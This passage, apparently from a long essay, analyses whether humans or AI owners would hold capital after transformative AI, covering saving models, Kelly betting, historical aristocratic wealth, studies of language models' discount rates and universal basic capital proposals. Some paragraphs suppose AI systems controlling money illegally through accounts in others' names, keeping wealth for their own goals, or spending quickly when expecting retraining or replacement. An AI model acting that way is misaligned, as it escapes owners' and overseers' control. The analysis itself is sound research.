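All these models treat patience as a fixed trait or something that changes with wealth. But people may also save more because they expect their wealth on a particular date to determine their future. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this motive. In the model, households expect transformative AI to arrive at an uncertain date. Once it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year and AI takes over all human labour. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth relative to everyone else's at the moment AI arrives.

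A parameter λ sets how much a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At λ = 0 every household gets the same amount of AI labour, and at λ = 1 a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more of it. Maresca runs the model with two sets of beliefs about the arrival date, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The table shows interest rates in the first year of the model.

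| Beliefs about arrival | One-year rate, λ = 0 | One-year rate, λ = 1 | 30-year rate, λ = 0 | 30-year rate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Interest rates rise because capital, unlike a bond, comes with a claim on future AI labour, so lenders want compensation for giving up the chance to buy capital. Households initially save around 80 percent of output. Since they are all identical and save equally, they all consume less without improving their relative position, which Maresca describes as a prisoner's dilemma.

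Maresca calls the 80 percent figure extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate it. Maresca also concedes that typical households are unlikely to share the forecasters' beliefs. A more serious problem is that the total amount of AI labour in the model never grows. Latecomers cannot have more of it built, which makes the race so intense. If firms can build AI labour as they build other machines, latecomers can still buy in, and wealth when AI arrives matters much less. Maresca mentions this alternative but leaves it for later work. Maresca also assumes that wealth buys a larger share of AI labour but doesn't specify how.

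Because the households in Maresca's model are identical, it can't be used to predict who would end up with the capital. It does suggest that ordinary discount rates may be a poor guide to how much people would save if they saw the transition coming. The extra saving need not be wasted for humans as a group. It leaves their shares relative to one another unchanged, but it increases the capital they own relative to that of anyone who doesn't save more. The model has no AI owners, so it doesn't show whether they would save more too.

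### Rich families or AI systems

In December 2025, Trammell and Patel applied similar reasoning to inequality among people. They argue that without strong redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs, and specifically to those who save most and invest for the long run. An heir who squandered the family fortune could not rebuild it by working. If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and avoided shocks after full automation, income inequality would stay very high but would not grow. They suggest a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all). The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Since the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, inequality would keep rising.

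Trammell and Patel add that the owners who end up with everything must be patient and also take roughly the amount of risk given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a risky asset returns 5 percentage points a year more than a safe one on average, with a yearly volatility of 20 percent. The Kelly investor puts 125 percent of their wealth into it, borrowing the extra 25 percent, and in the long run their wealth grows 3.1 points a year faster than the safe rate. A more cautious investor with γ = 2 holds half as much and gains 2.3 points. An investor who holds twice the Kelly amount does no better than the safe rate.

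This is mildly reassuring about AI owners with a γ near zero. They would save almost everything, but they would also bet far too much and would almost certainly be ruined. The AI owners that last are more likely to have a γ close to 1 and a very low discount rate.

In a comment under the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that AIs, not rich people, would end up with the wealth. He expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero because rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, outsiders cannot easily buy a slice of all of them through an index fund, and AIs would know better than people which ones to own. He adds that as labour lost its value, states would depend less on human officials, soldiers and voters, so people could not count on governments to protect their property. He also criticises the essay for treating human preferences as fixed, when a culture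 increasingly shaped by AI could change what people want.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts, but not AIs, as a growing class of owner. He argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, those instructed to seek the best returns will get them and end up with all the capital. He also doubts that anybody's property rights would survive such a transition.

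Kulveit's argument is mostly about returns. It doesn't require AI owners to be patient, because a gap in returns shifts the odds just as a gap in spending does. But human investors could hire AI advisers too. Trammell and Patel assume that the same fee will eventually buy everyone the same quality of AI advice, in which case superior knowledge would not by itself favour AI owners over human ones. The remaining disagreement is whether the advisers would work for their clients or for themselves. Kulveit is right that their essay doesn't address this. But his figure of roughly zero depends on most human wealth being managed badly, disloyally or by humans, and he doesn't show that it would be.

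### How an AI system could come to control wealth

The law generally lets people, companies, governments and other legal persons own things. AI systems are not legal persons, so an AI system cannot own a bank account, a share or a building, and what it earns belongs to whoever owns or rents it.

An AI system can gain control of assets more easily than it can gain legal ownership of them. *EconEvals*, a 2025 set of economic tests for language models, cites Bloomberg reports that Visa had launched AI agents for shopping and that JPMorgan had replaced its outside proxy advisers with AI for voting its US shares. In both cases people or firms still own the assets and can take back the decisions. They could lose control without any change in the law. A company's directors might approve whatever its AI manager proposed until nobody remembered how to make the decisions without it. A founder might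 die after setting up a trust that told an AI system to reinvest for 500 years. An AI system could also control money illegally by using accounts in somebody else's name.

Letting AIs legally own property would be a larger step. Mowshowitz notes that some writers, including Guive Assadi, want to give AIs property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. An AI system that could keep its earnings would have a wage, unlike human rentiers, who had lost theirs. In Mitra and Sorger's model, the most patient household can start with nothing and still end up with everything because it saves from its wages. An AI system that earned a wage and was the most patient owner would not need initial wealth either.

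### Reasons to expect patience, or not

An AI system doesn't have to age, and it has no children who might want different things. Its developer could instruct it to reinvest everything. This suggests that a patient AI owner is possible, but it doesn't show that a typical one would be patient.

The patience of the typical AI owner may not matter much. Ramsey's logic applies among AI owners as well as between them and humans, so the impatient ones lose share to the patient ones. Suppose humans hold 90 percent of all wealth and spend 4 percent of their wealth each year. AI owners hold the other 10 percent. Nine tenths of that belongs to systems that spend 6 percent a year, and one tenth to systems that spend 0.5 percent. On average, AI owners start out less patient than humans. The human share rises to 92 percent over about 30 years, then starts to fall, and reaches half after about 128 years.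 For decades, anyone watching the totals would conclude that AI owners were no threat to the human share.

Insecurity, by contrast, discourages saving. In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, people save only if they are patient enough for the return to make up for both the wait and the chance of dying before they can enjoy the money. At a net return of 10 percent with no risk of death, someone saves if they value next year's satisfaction at least 91 percent as much as this year's. If the yearly risk of death is 5 percent, they must value it almost 96 percent as much. If the risk is 10 percent, nobody who discounts the future at all will save. An AI system that expected its developer to retrain or replace it within a few years might likewise spend what it controlled while it could.

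This applies only if the system cares about being the one to use the money. If it wants some goal achieved and expects a successor to pursue the same goal, the prospect of being replaced gives it no reason to hurry. A drawback of granting an AI owner secure property rights is that they would also make it more willing to wait.

### Measuring patience in language models

Researchers have begun to ask language models to choose between money now and more money later. *EconEvals* (2025) reports the most careful of these tests, in which 16 models chose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The test varied the later sum in small steps, repeated each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options half the time. *EconEvals* then gives the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

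The rates range from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9 percent, Claude 4.5 Opus at 5.3 percent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 11.3 percent. Newer models were usually more consistent, but not always more patient. The researchers also tested six models with 36 different names for the user. Differences between models explained 97.9 percent of the variation in the rates, and the names had no significant effect.

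The models were choosing on behalf of a user, and a sensible adviser would compare the later payment with what the user could earn on $100 in the meantime, regardless of the adviser's own patience. A rate of 5 percent may mostly reflect what a model has learned about savings accounts. If these were the discount rates of AI owners with γ = 1, the owners would spend between 3.8 and 11.4 percent of their wealth each year. All but two of the 16 would spend a larger share of their wealth than people who spend 4 percent, so the human share would rise relative to theirs.

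Other tests give very different numbers. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire for people, which fits choices to the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is what a sum A is worth today if it arrives in D days, and a higher k means less patience. People typically have a k of around 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth $72 now. The models' values were three to eight times lower, which makes it worth $88 to $95. This sounds patient, but the same formula makes $100 in a year worth only $39 to $63 to the models. The interest rates in *EconEvals* put it at roughly $90 to $96. The two studies tested different models, but a gap that large suggests that the answers depend heavily on the questionnaire.

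*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models a series of choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which question they would switch to the later payment. Refusing to wait four weeks for an extra cent implies an annual discount rate of at least 95 percent, but someone may refuse simply because they don't care about a cent. Two models gave identical answers in every trial, and others gave scattered ones. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini reliably became more patient when told to be future-oriented and less patient when told to be present-oriented. Both also chose more patiently when told to act as an AI agent. This might reflect what they have learned about how AIs are supposed to behave, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

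Many models don't have a consistent discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become more likely to choose the later sum as the reward for waiting rose relative to the delay. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could respect a deadline. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, but the money had to be available within one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model at the centre of their study, chose the sum that would arrive too late about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of 30 models, only frontier ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family got 95 to 100 percent right. Some smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

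Developers can also change these preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside Qwen3-4B that corresponds to long-term thinking. Amplifying it more than tripled the odds that the model would prefer a long-term answer, although amplifying it further made the model's writing worse. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all 12 models they tested were risk-averse, but to different degrees and not consistently across prompts. They also found that further training could give a model a chosen attitude to risk. A developer who wanted an AI system to invest in line with the Kelly rule could presumably train it to.

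None of these experiments involves a system that owns anything or spends money for purposes of its own. They cover months or years, while the human share depends on behaviour over decades or centuries. They can show whether a model chooses consistently, what it does by default when managing a user's money, and how easily someone can change that. These findings are useful for judging a trustee, but they give little basis for predicting an AI owner's spending rate. A better experiment would measure that rate directly. It would give an AI agent a fund and a goal, let it decide each period how much to spend on the goal and how much to reinvest, and vary the return and the chance that the agent is replaced. Even then, an average across today's models would be a poor guide to the most patient system that anyone might build, which is the one that ends up with the capital in Ramsey's model.

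## Choosing what to own

Humans could be as patient as the AI owners and still lose share by owning assets with lower returns. Suppose both groups spend the same fraction of their wealth, but human investments return 8 percent a year and the AI owners' investments return 10 percent. The ratio of human wealth to the AI owners' wealth shrinks by 2 percent a year, just as it would with equal returns and a spending gap of 2 points, and a human share of 90 percent falls to half in about 110 years. People could grow much richer in the meantime, so an 8 percent return might seem fine to them.

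### Why old owners might miss the new capital

The AI researcher Beren argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that humans should expect to fall behind in this way, even if they start out owning everything and nobody takes it by force. Before the industrial revolution, capital mostly meant farmland, which earned a modest and predictable return. Factories and railways earned far more, and industrialists who started with little soon overtook the landowners. AI may likewise create kinds of capital that today's owners don't hold or understand. Kulveit's objection to Trammell and Patel draws on this argument.

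An index fund, which holds a small piece of every company on a list, would miss much of the growth in an economic upheaval. The list consists of established companies, and most of the growth goes to newcomers. No fund owns a share of every start-up, even within Silicon Valley. Some newcomers also need very little outside money. An early industrialist could buy one mill with a small loan and pay for the next from profits, so investors couldn't buy a share until the founder chose to sell.

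Beren adds that wealth would pass to newcomers even if human owners acted together as a monopoly. Suppose they rent out identical machines, and three AI-run firms could make $100, $120 and $150 with one. If the owners must charge every firm the same rent, they earn the most at $100, which leaves the firms with $70 in total. To collect that too, the owners would have to know what each firm could make. Feudal landlords came close to collecting the full surplus because they knew what a field would yield, but they did not know what a factory on the same field could earn.

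### How much a small leak costs

If 1 percent of the old owners' share escapes to newcomers in each round of growth, then after n rounds

share(n) = share(0) × 0.99^n

and half the share is gone after 69 rounds. Beren doesn't define a round, but a doubling of the economy is a natural choice. At 3 percent growth a year, 69 doublings take about 1,600 years. At 30 percent they take about 180 years, and in Hanson's em economy, which doubles every month, they take less than six. Beren also thinks the real leak is much bigger, because incumbents today probably capture less than half of the value that growth creates. If half the share escaped in every round, less than 1 percent of it would remain after seven.

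This calculation takes the leak out of everything the old owners have. It seems more natural to take it out of growth alone, since newcomers compete for new wealth and the old owners keep what they already had. Suppose a fraction ℓ of growth leaks, so that the old owners' wealth grows at only (1 − ℓ) times the rate of the whole economy. By the time the economy is G times larger, their wealth has grown by a factor of G^(1−ℓ), and

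share = share(0) × G^(−ℓ)

The table starts humans at 90 percent and assumes that AI owners keep everything that leaks.

| Fraction of growth that leaks | Human share after 1,000-fold growth | Human share after millionfold growth | Growth of human wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 78% | 871,000-fold |
| 10% | 45% | 23% | 251,000-fold |
| 50% | 3% | 0.09% | 1,000-fold |

On this version, a 1 percent leak halves the human share only after the economy has doubled a hundred times, to about 10^30 times its present size. That is tolerable. A 50 percent leak is ruinous to the share, although even then humans end up a thousand times richer. Faster growth makes the loss happen sooner but doesn't change how much of their share humans have lost by the time the economy reaches a given size. A fixed spending gap, by contrast, reduces the share less per doubling when growth is fast.

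#### Who keeps what leaks

In the industrial revolution, the newcomers who overtook the landowners were other people, so humanity's share of wealth stayed at 100 percent. The same would be true in an automated economy if humans owned all the new firms. If an AI system founds a company and people own the system, the profits go to those people. The three firms in the rental example would pass their $70 on to their shareholders. Beren's conclusion therefore holds only if AI systems keep money for their own goals. If they keep only a tenth of what leaks, a 10 percent leak costs humans no more than the 1 percent leak in the table.

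The long-run human share also depends on whether AI owners lose any of their share back to humans. Suppose that in each round humans lose 1 percent of their share to AI owners, and AI owners lose 0.25 percent of theirs to new firms that humans own. The human share then settles at 20 percent instead of falling to zero. Humans who couldn't work would have to found those firms through AI systems that they owned and that stayed loyal.

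The leak may also be smaller than it was for landowners because AI systems are easy to copy. Beren notes that industrialists could keep most of what they made partly because few people had their skills, while many landowners had sites to rent. If a thousand copies of the best AI manager compete to run the same machine, the machine's owner can negotiate favorable terms.

#### A measure from the stock market

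Bernstein and Arnott (2003) report in *Earnings Growth* that US stock prices and dividends grew 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy during the 20th century, because part of the economy's growth came from new enterprises. With the same gap, existing shares in an economy growing 3 percent a year would miss roughly two thirds of the growth.

But the figure describes a single share of stock, and its owner also receives dividends. Suppose the economy grows 3 percent a year, share prices grow 1 percent and dividends are 4 percent of the price. If an owner spends all the dividends, their wealth grows 2 points a year more slowly than the economy, and their share of the economy shrinks. If they reinvest the dividends, their wealth grows 5 percent a year and their share of the economy rises. Ritter (2005), in *Economic growth and equity returns*, explains that share prices lag the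 economy when people put their savings into new firms, because the gains belong to those investors and not to the existing shareholders.

Owners may therefore be able to solve the indexing problem by using income from old companies to finance new ones, so that they own part of whatever replaces the old companies. This works only if the new companies need money and sell shares early enough for the buyers to share in the growth.

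### What happened to landed wealth

Beren's main evidence is the fate of the aristocracy. Landowners held most of the capital and controlled the government when the industrial revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players, even in countries that had no political revolution. Land certainly became a less important form of capital. The economist John Kay notes that farm estates were the main form of capital in Britain and France two centuries ago, whereas homes now make up more than half the value of physical assets.

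Britain's aristocratic families did better than their land. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) uses all the available probate records of British hereditary peers, which record the value of what each peer owned at death. Peers' average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression of the late 19th century, in absolute terms or relative to the economy. It declined seriously with the Second World War. *The British aristocracy*, an article in The Conversation on the same research, puts the average in today's money at over £20 million early in the 20th century, about £5 million after the war and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. The average peer never dropped out of the richest 1 percent.

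*A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (2023) finds that British peers' wealth followed that of the richest 1 percent in general, whose share of the country's wealth fell from about 70 percent at the end of the 19th century to under 20 percent in the early 1980s. It dates the start of the peers' decline to the years after the First World War, when the top rate of inheritance tax doubled from 20 to 40 percent. It finds no reliable link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland.

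That last result is weaker than it looks. To keep the records consistent, the study leaves out property held under family settlements, which included much of the great families' land. The records also begin in 1858, when British industrialisation was already well advanced, so they can't show how far landowners had fallen behind by then.

Families that moved into industry are a better test of whether choosing the right capital is enough. The historian F. M. L. Thompson, whose work *A Reconsideration* discusses, put the income from land in the 1920s at 3 percent, against 7 to 8 percent from securities. If one family held land and another held securities, and both reinvested all their income at those rates, the second family's wealth would double relative to the first's about every 15 years, ignoring changes in price. The historian David Cannadine describes a few grandees who had been buying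 a wide range of shares since the 1880s and were still extraordinarily rich in the 1970s. In Belgium, The Brussels Times' *A dying breed?* counts 54 noble families among the richest 500. They own 56 percent of the 500 families' combined wealth, much of it in brewing, chemicals and building materials. But some of them, such as the Solvays, were industrialists before they were nobles, and a list of the richest families leaves out the nobles who failed.

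New capital didn't protect everyone who owned it. Bond and Morton find that businessmen who received peerages were at first much richer than the old landed peers, but the difference disappeared. If landowners had declined mainly because they held the wrong assets, the business families should have stayed ahead. Taxes and the general levelling of wealth seem to have mattered more, at least in the 20th century.

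The comparison therefore provides about half of the support Beren's argument needs. A dominant class lost much of its share while staying rich, and by the 1980s peers' wealth was returning to Victorian levels in real terms but not relative to the economy. But the British records don't show that failing to own the new capital was the main cause, and the wealth the peers lost went to other people.

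### Who gets the best returns

Even investors who know what to buy may not be able to buy it. Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that between 1980 and 2010 the biggest American university endowments earned unusually high returns, and that returns rose with endowment size. Bigger funds can hire better managers and buy assets that smaller ones can't. Much of each year's growth comes from small, young firms that expand very quickly by taking business from older ones. These young firms are usually private, so only founders, early employees and large investors own them.

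Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time of the essay. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to assess. A small investor can't investigate a secret process and won't pay much for a share in it, so the firm sells to a large investor who can. If wealth became very concentrated, firms would have even less reason to list on a stock exchange to raise money from everyone else.

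Suppose private firms hold 19 percent of corporate capital and earn 20 percent a year, while public firms earn 10 percent. Corporate capital as a whole then earns 11.9 percent, so someone who can buy only public shares falls behind by 1.9 percentage points a year. The gap is smaller if public companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

Size matters because managing a large fortune well takes the same work as managing a small one. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, give the example of someone who can add 5 percentage points to their return by researching investments full time. This is worth $50 million a year to someone with $1 billion, but only $500 to someone with $10,000. They also report that richer Norwegians earn higher returns even within the same asset class, which fits this explanation. Swedish data suggest instead that the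 rich earn higher returns mostly because they take more risk, in which case poorer people could copy them without special knowledge.

AI advisers could shrink these differences by making research nearly free, and pooled funds could spread its cost across many savers. A research budget of $1 million a year is 10 percent of a $10 million fund but 0.001 percent of a $100 billion one. Trammell and Patel accept that AI might make private technology easier to value and small savings easier to pool. But they doubt the gap would close completely, and they think it very unlikely that the poor would ever earn more than the rich.

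In Best and Dogra's model, cheaper advice and better funds increase inequality in the long run. If managing money full time adds only half a percentage point to the return instead of 5, only a very rich person gains enough to give up a job for it. Eventually these few people set the return on capital, and everyone else earns a slightly lower return, spends down their savings and lives on wages. Under full automation, that choice would disappear, because nobody would have a wage to give up and AI systems would do the managing. But unequal returns might still concentrate wealth, because even a small gap can shift nearly all of it to the people with the higher return if the gap never closes.

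The human share, though, depends on whether humans or AIs get the higher returns that large investors earn. When rich people outperform poor people, the human total doesn't change. If humans start with 90 percent of all wealth, they are the large investors, and an AI owner with a small fund can't get into the best deals. But humans would have this advantage only if they pooled their money, in public or private funds.

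### How much risk to take

Owners with access to the same investments can still see their wealth grow at different rates if they take different amounts of risk. The Kelly rule is to take the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. It is based on the fact that a percentage loss reduces long-run growth more than an equal percentage gain raises it. A fund that gains 20 percent one year and loses 20 percent the next has an average return of zero but ends up with 96 percent of what it started with.

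Let x be the fraction of wealth in a risky asset, μ the asset's average return in excess of a safe one, and σ its volatility, which is roughly the size of a typical yearly swing. The risky asset then adds about

xμ − x²σ²/2

to the fund's yearly growth. The first term is the extra return, and the second is the cost of the swings. Doubling x doubles the extra return but quadruples the cost, so growth rises at first and then falls. It peaks at x = μ/σ². With the earlier example's excess return of 5 percent and volatility of 20 percent, that is 0.05/0.04, which is where the partly borrowed 125 percent comes from.

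| Wealth in the risky asset | Growth added per year | Typical yearly swing in wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 10% |
| 100% | 3.0 points | 20% |
| 125% (Kelly) | 3.1 points | 25% |
| 200% | 2.0 points | 40% |
| 250% | 0 | 50% |
| 300% | −3.0 points | 60% |

If humans kept half their wealth in the risky asset while AI owners followed the Kelly rule, human wealth would grow about 1.1 points a year more slowly. At equal spending rates, the human share would fall from 90 to 50 percent in about 195 years. A spending gap of 3.5 points would cause the same fall in a third of the time.

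Taking too much risk is worse than taking too little. A cautious investor gives up at most the 3.1 points that the Kelly investor gains over the safe asset, but the loss from taking too much risk has no limit. Real markets also fall suddenly, which the formula doesn't account for. A drop of a third wipes out an investor who holds 300 percent, while it takes a drop of 80 percent to wipe out the Kelly investor.

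Nobody knows the true excess return in advance, which is another reason to hold less than the rule implies. Suppose investors believe it is 5 percent and it turns out to be 3 percent. The full 125 percent position then adds only 0.6 percentage points of growth, while half that position adds 1.1, close to the most any position could add.

Not everyone can hold 125 percent, since every borrower needs a lender. If all the large owners followed the rule, they would bid up the price of risky assets until the excess return fell to 4 percent. They would then hold exactly 100 percent, which means owning the whole market without borrowing. Trammell and Patel advise people who aren't already rich to take unusually large risks, even though they will probably go bust, because they have no other hope of catching up. This would be bad advice for humans as a group, since they start out ahead.

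### Homes, land, shares and chips

A home is the main asset of many people who own anything, but it is probably the worst claim on an automated economy. By Trammell and Patel's figures, real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. An ordinary house doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy, and much of its value comes from being near other people's jobs and businesses. Suppose a household has half its wealth in a house that never rises in real value and half in a fund that grows 10 percent a year. After 20 years it has 57 percent as much as a household that put everything into the fund, and in the long run it has half as much. This is a one-time loss, like the cost of a fixed budget, and the household gets somewhere to live in return.

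Land without a house on it is a bet on the later stages of growth. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If natural resources' share of income eventually rose from 5 percent to 100 percent, as Trammell and Patel expect, resource owners' income would grow twenty times as much as the economy. But an owner who earned 10 percentage points a year less than other investors while waiting for that rise would lose the twentyfold gain in 30 years. New supply is also a risk. Kay notes that the opening of North America reduced the value of farms in Britain and France, and factories at sea or in space could likewise reduce the value of land in Montana.

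Buying public shares is the easiest way to own a broad portion of the capital in an AI economy. Trammell and Patel expect an index fund's dividends to rise with automation, even if share prices fall. A fund limited to AI developers would be too narrow, because most of the gains from a new technology usually go to people other than its developers. Railways, for example, enriched the people who shipped goods more than the people who built the lines. However, an index fund excludes private firms, and its holders have little practical power over managers.

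*Hedging the Singularity*, a 2026 paper, attributes the high price of AI shares partly to investors buying them as insurance in case AI displaces their other income. The insurance is incomplete because some of the gains would go to restricted shares in AI companies, which investors can't trade. If this is right, AI shares could be worth holding even at a price that makes their average return disappointing, since they pay off when their owners most need the money.

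Buying private equity, meaning shares in companies that aren't on a stock exchange, comes closest to owning the new companies. A single start-up is a poor way to preserve wealth because it will probably fail. But if a thousand people each own a different start-up, they collectively own all the winners among them, so the human share can hold up even if most of these people lose their money. A pooled fund instead gives each person the average result. The main drawback is fees, since a fund that charges 2 percent a year has to beat the market by 2 percentage points for its clients to keep up with investors who pay no fees.

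Computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete very quickly, though it looks like the most direct claim on AI. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, lose 30 percent of their value a year, compared with the 5 to 10 percent that economists used to assume for capital in general. After five years, $100 of chips is worth about $17. To earn a net return of 10 percent, the owner must collect rent equal to 40 percent of the chips' value each year and use three quarters of it to replace the value lost. An owner who spends all the rent has a spending rate of 40 percent, even if it feels like spending only income.

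## Choosing who holds the capital and how much may be spent

A chip owner who spends all the rent runs down the capital without meaning to, and a family, a foundation or a government can make the same mistake. People who want to keep their share therefore need a rule for how much they may spend and a holder who will stick to it.

### How much control to give citizens

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares what a government could give people who can't earn, and orders the options by how much control over capital ordinary people would get. It doesn't cover how the government would raise the money.

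Philanthropy gives citizens no control over capital. Robot owners might make a yearly gift to everyone else because each owner values the other owners' cooperation, which happens to depend on making the gift. One shock or renegotiation could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives citizens a little control, since they vote for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. With a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a government owns, the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a firm moves. Universal basic capital gives people their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them, so they can vote and collect dividends without going through the state. In the most extreme version, each citizen would own particular machines and a switch to shut them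 down, and using the switch would work rather like going on strike. Trammell and Ho include the switches mainly to show how far the idea could go, and warn that doing it badly would be very dangerous.

The ordering is approximate. For example, a sovereign fund that votes as one large shareholder might give citizens more influence over companies than they would have as millions of small shareholders who never coordinate.

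The case for giving people capital and not just cash is that cash payments could stop. Democracy and the welfare state spread after industrialisation, perhaps because elites had come to need workers who could read, organise and strike. Elites who no longer needed workers would not have to keep paying them. Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, above all the old. That is some comfort, but taxpayers expect to grow old themselves, and an AI that owned capital would have no similar reason to support humans who can't find work.

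People could use a basic income to buy shares themselves, so it isn't obvious that a government should buy shares for them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might be better if the government did. People used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership protects everyone if concentrated capital can buy political or military power. And a large fund may get returns that small investors can't. The risk that people save too little matters most for the human share. If a government gives people cash worth 4 percent of all human wealth each year and they consume it, the spending rate is 4 percent. If it instead gives them shares they can't sell, they can consume only the dividends.

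Private holders can limit spending too. In a family trust, trustees own the assets and manage them for beneficiaries the founder named. A foundation owns and manages assets for a purpose, such as curing a disease.

Shares that people can't sell have a precedent. In 1971 the US Congress settled Alaska Native land claims by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations, and most eligible Natives received 100 shares in one of them. Congress barred shareholders from selling for 20 years and later extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Ownership has stayed largely Native for half a century. Russia let its citizens sell the privatisation vouchers it gave them in 1992, and many quickly did so for very little. A different flaw in the Alaskan scheme was that children born after the law passed got no shares unless they inherited some or the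 existing shareholders voted to issue more and dilute their own.

### Universal basic capital in 2026

The largest scheme under way is Trump Accounts, a US programme for children. The IRS lets parents claim a $1,000 federal contribution for each child who is a US citizen born from 2025 through 2028. Until the year the child turns 18, the money can go only into low-cost index investments, and almost no withdrawals are possible (PLANADVISER, *IRS, Treasury Explain How to Open Trump Accounts*). After that, the account generally follows the rules of an ordinary retirement account (PLANSPONSOR, *IRS Proposes Rules for ‘Trump Accounts’*). Those rules discourage early withdrawals with taxes and penalties but do not prevent them, so account holders can spend the money once they are adults.

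By October 2026 the Treasury had automatically opened accounts for more than 60 million children, bringing the total to nearly 70 million, though families must still claim them, according to Asian Journal's *Treasury creates investment accounts for 60 million more children* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Trump Accounts explained*, reports that family and friends have contributed over $1 billion, and that SpaceX and Elon Musk have promised two SpaceX shares to every active account. The total has passed $9 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). The programme has built a way to deliver capital to nearly every child, but so far that total is only about $130 per account, and less than a hundredth of one percent of American household wealth.

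California has done less than its publicity suggests. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) on May 21, but the order does not give anyone new capital. The California Governor's Office's press release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), lists "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state will explore. That phrase does not appear in the order. The closest provision is an instruction to the state's business office to evaluate and, where appropriate, support worker-owned companies. Newsom also told the labour agency to review policies for displaced workers within 180 days, including severance paid in stock. The review was due to the governor by November 17 and does not have to be published. The order also cites CalKIDS, an existing programme that invests up to $1,500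 for each child.

#### A public stake in AI companies

The most ambitious plan is a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund at $7 trillion and suggests that a 5 percent annual payout would give every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

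According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, new AI companies would owe the tax once they passed a size threshold of $200 million. This addresses the leak to newcomers that Beren describes, because the public would get half of each successful newcomer without having to spot it early. The public would still own nothing in the many firms outside AI that might gain most from the technology.

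The payout is harder to reconcile with public control. Fast-growing companies usually pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the 5 percent. If it sold 5 percent of its holding each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to 30 percent in ten years and 18 percent in twenty. The fund would also bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and people who relied on its payout would receive less. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear such losses, not the government, but although the government would have paid nothing for the shares, its fund would still own half of each company.

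The idea has support inside the industry. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated giving 5 percent of leading AI companies to US sovereign funds. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone would be enough, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei still discusses a tax-funded basic income. Newsom has also called for the federal government to own a stake, according to *Newsom urges a national 'billionaires' tax' while fighting one in California* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026).

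Critics see a conflict of interest in government ownership of AI companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want the state as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. Both objections are stronger against a fund that holds only AI companies. A fund that owned a share of the whole economy would lose much less if regulators made one industry less profitable.

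### How much a fund may spend

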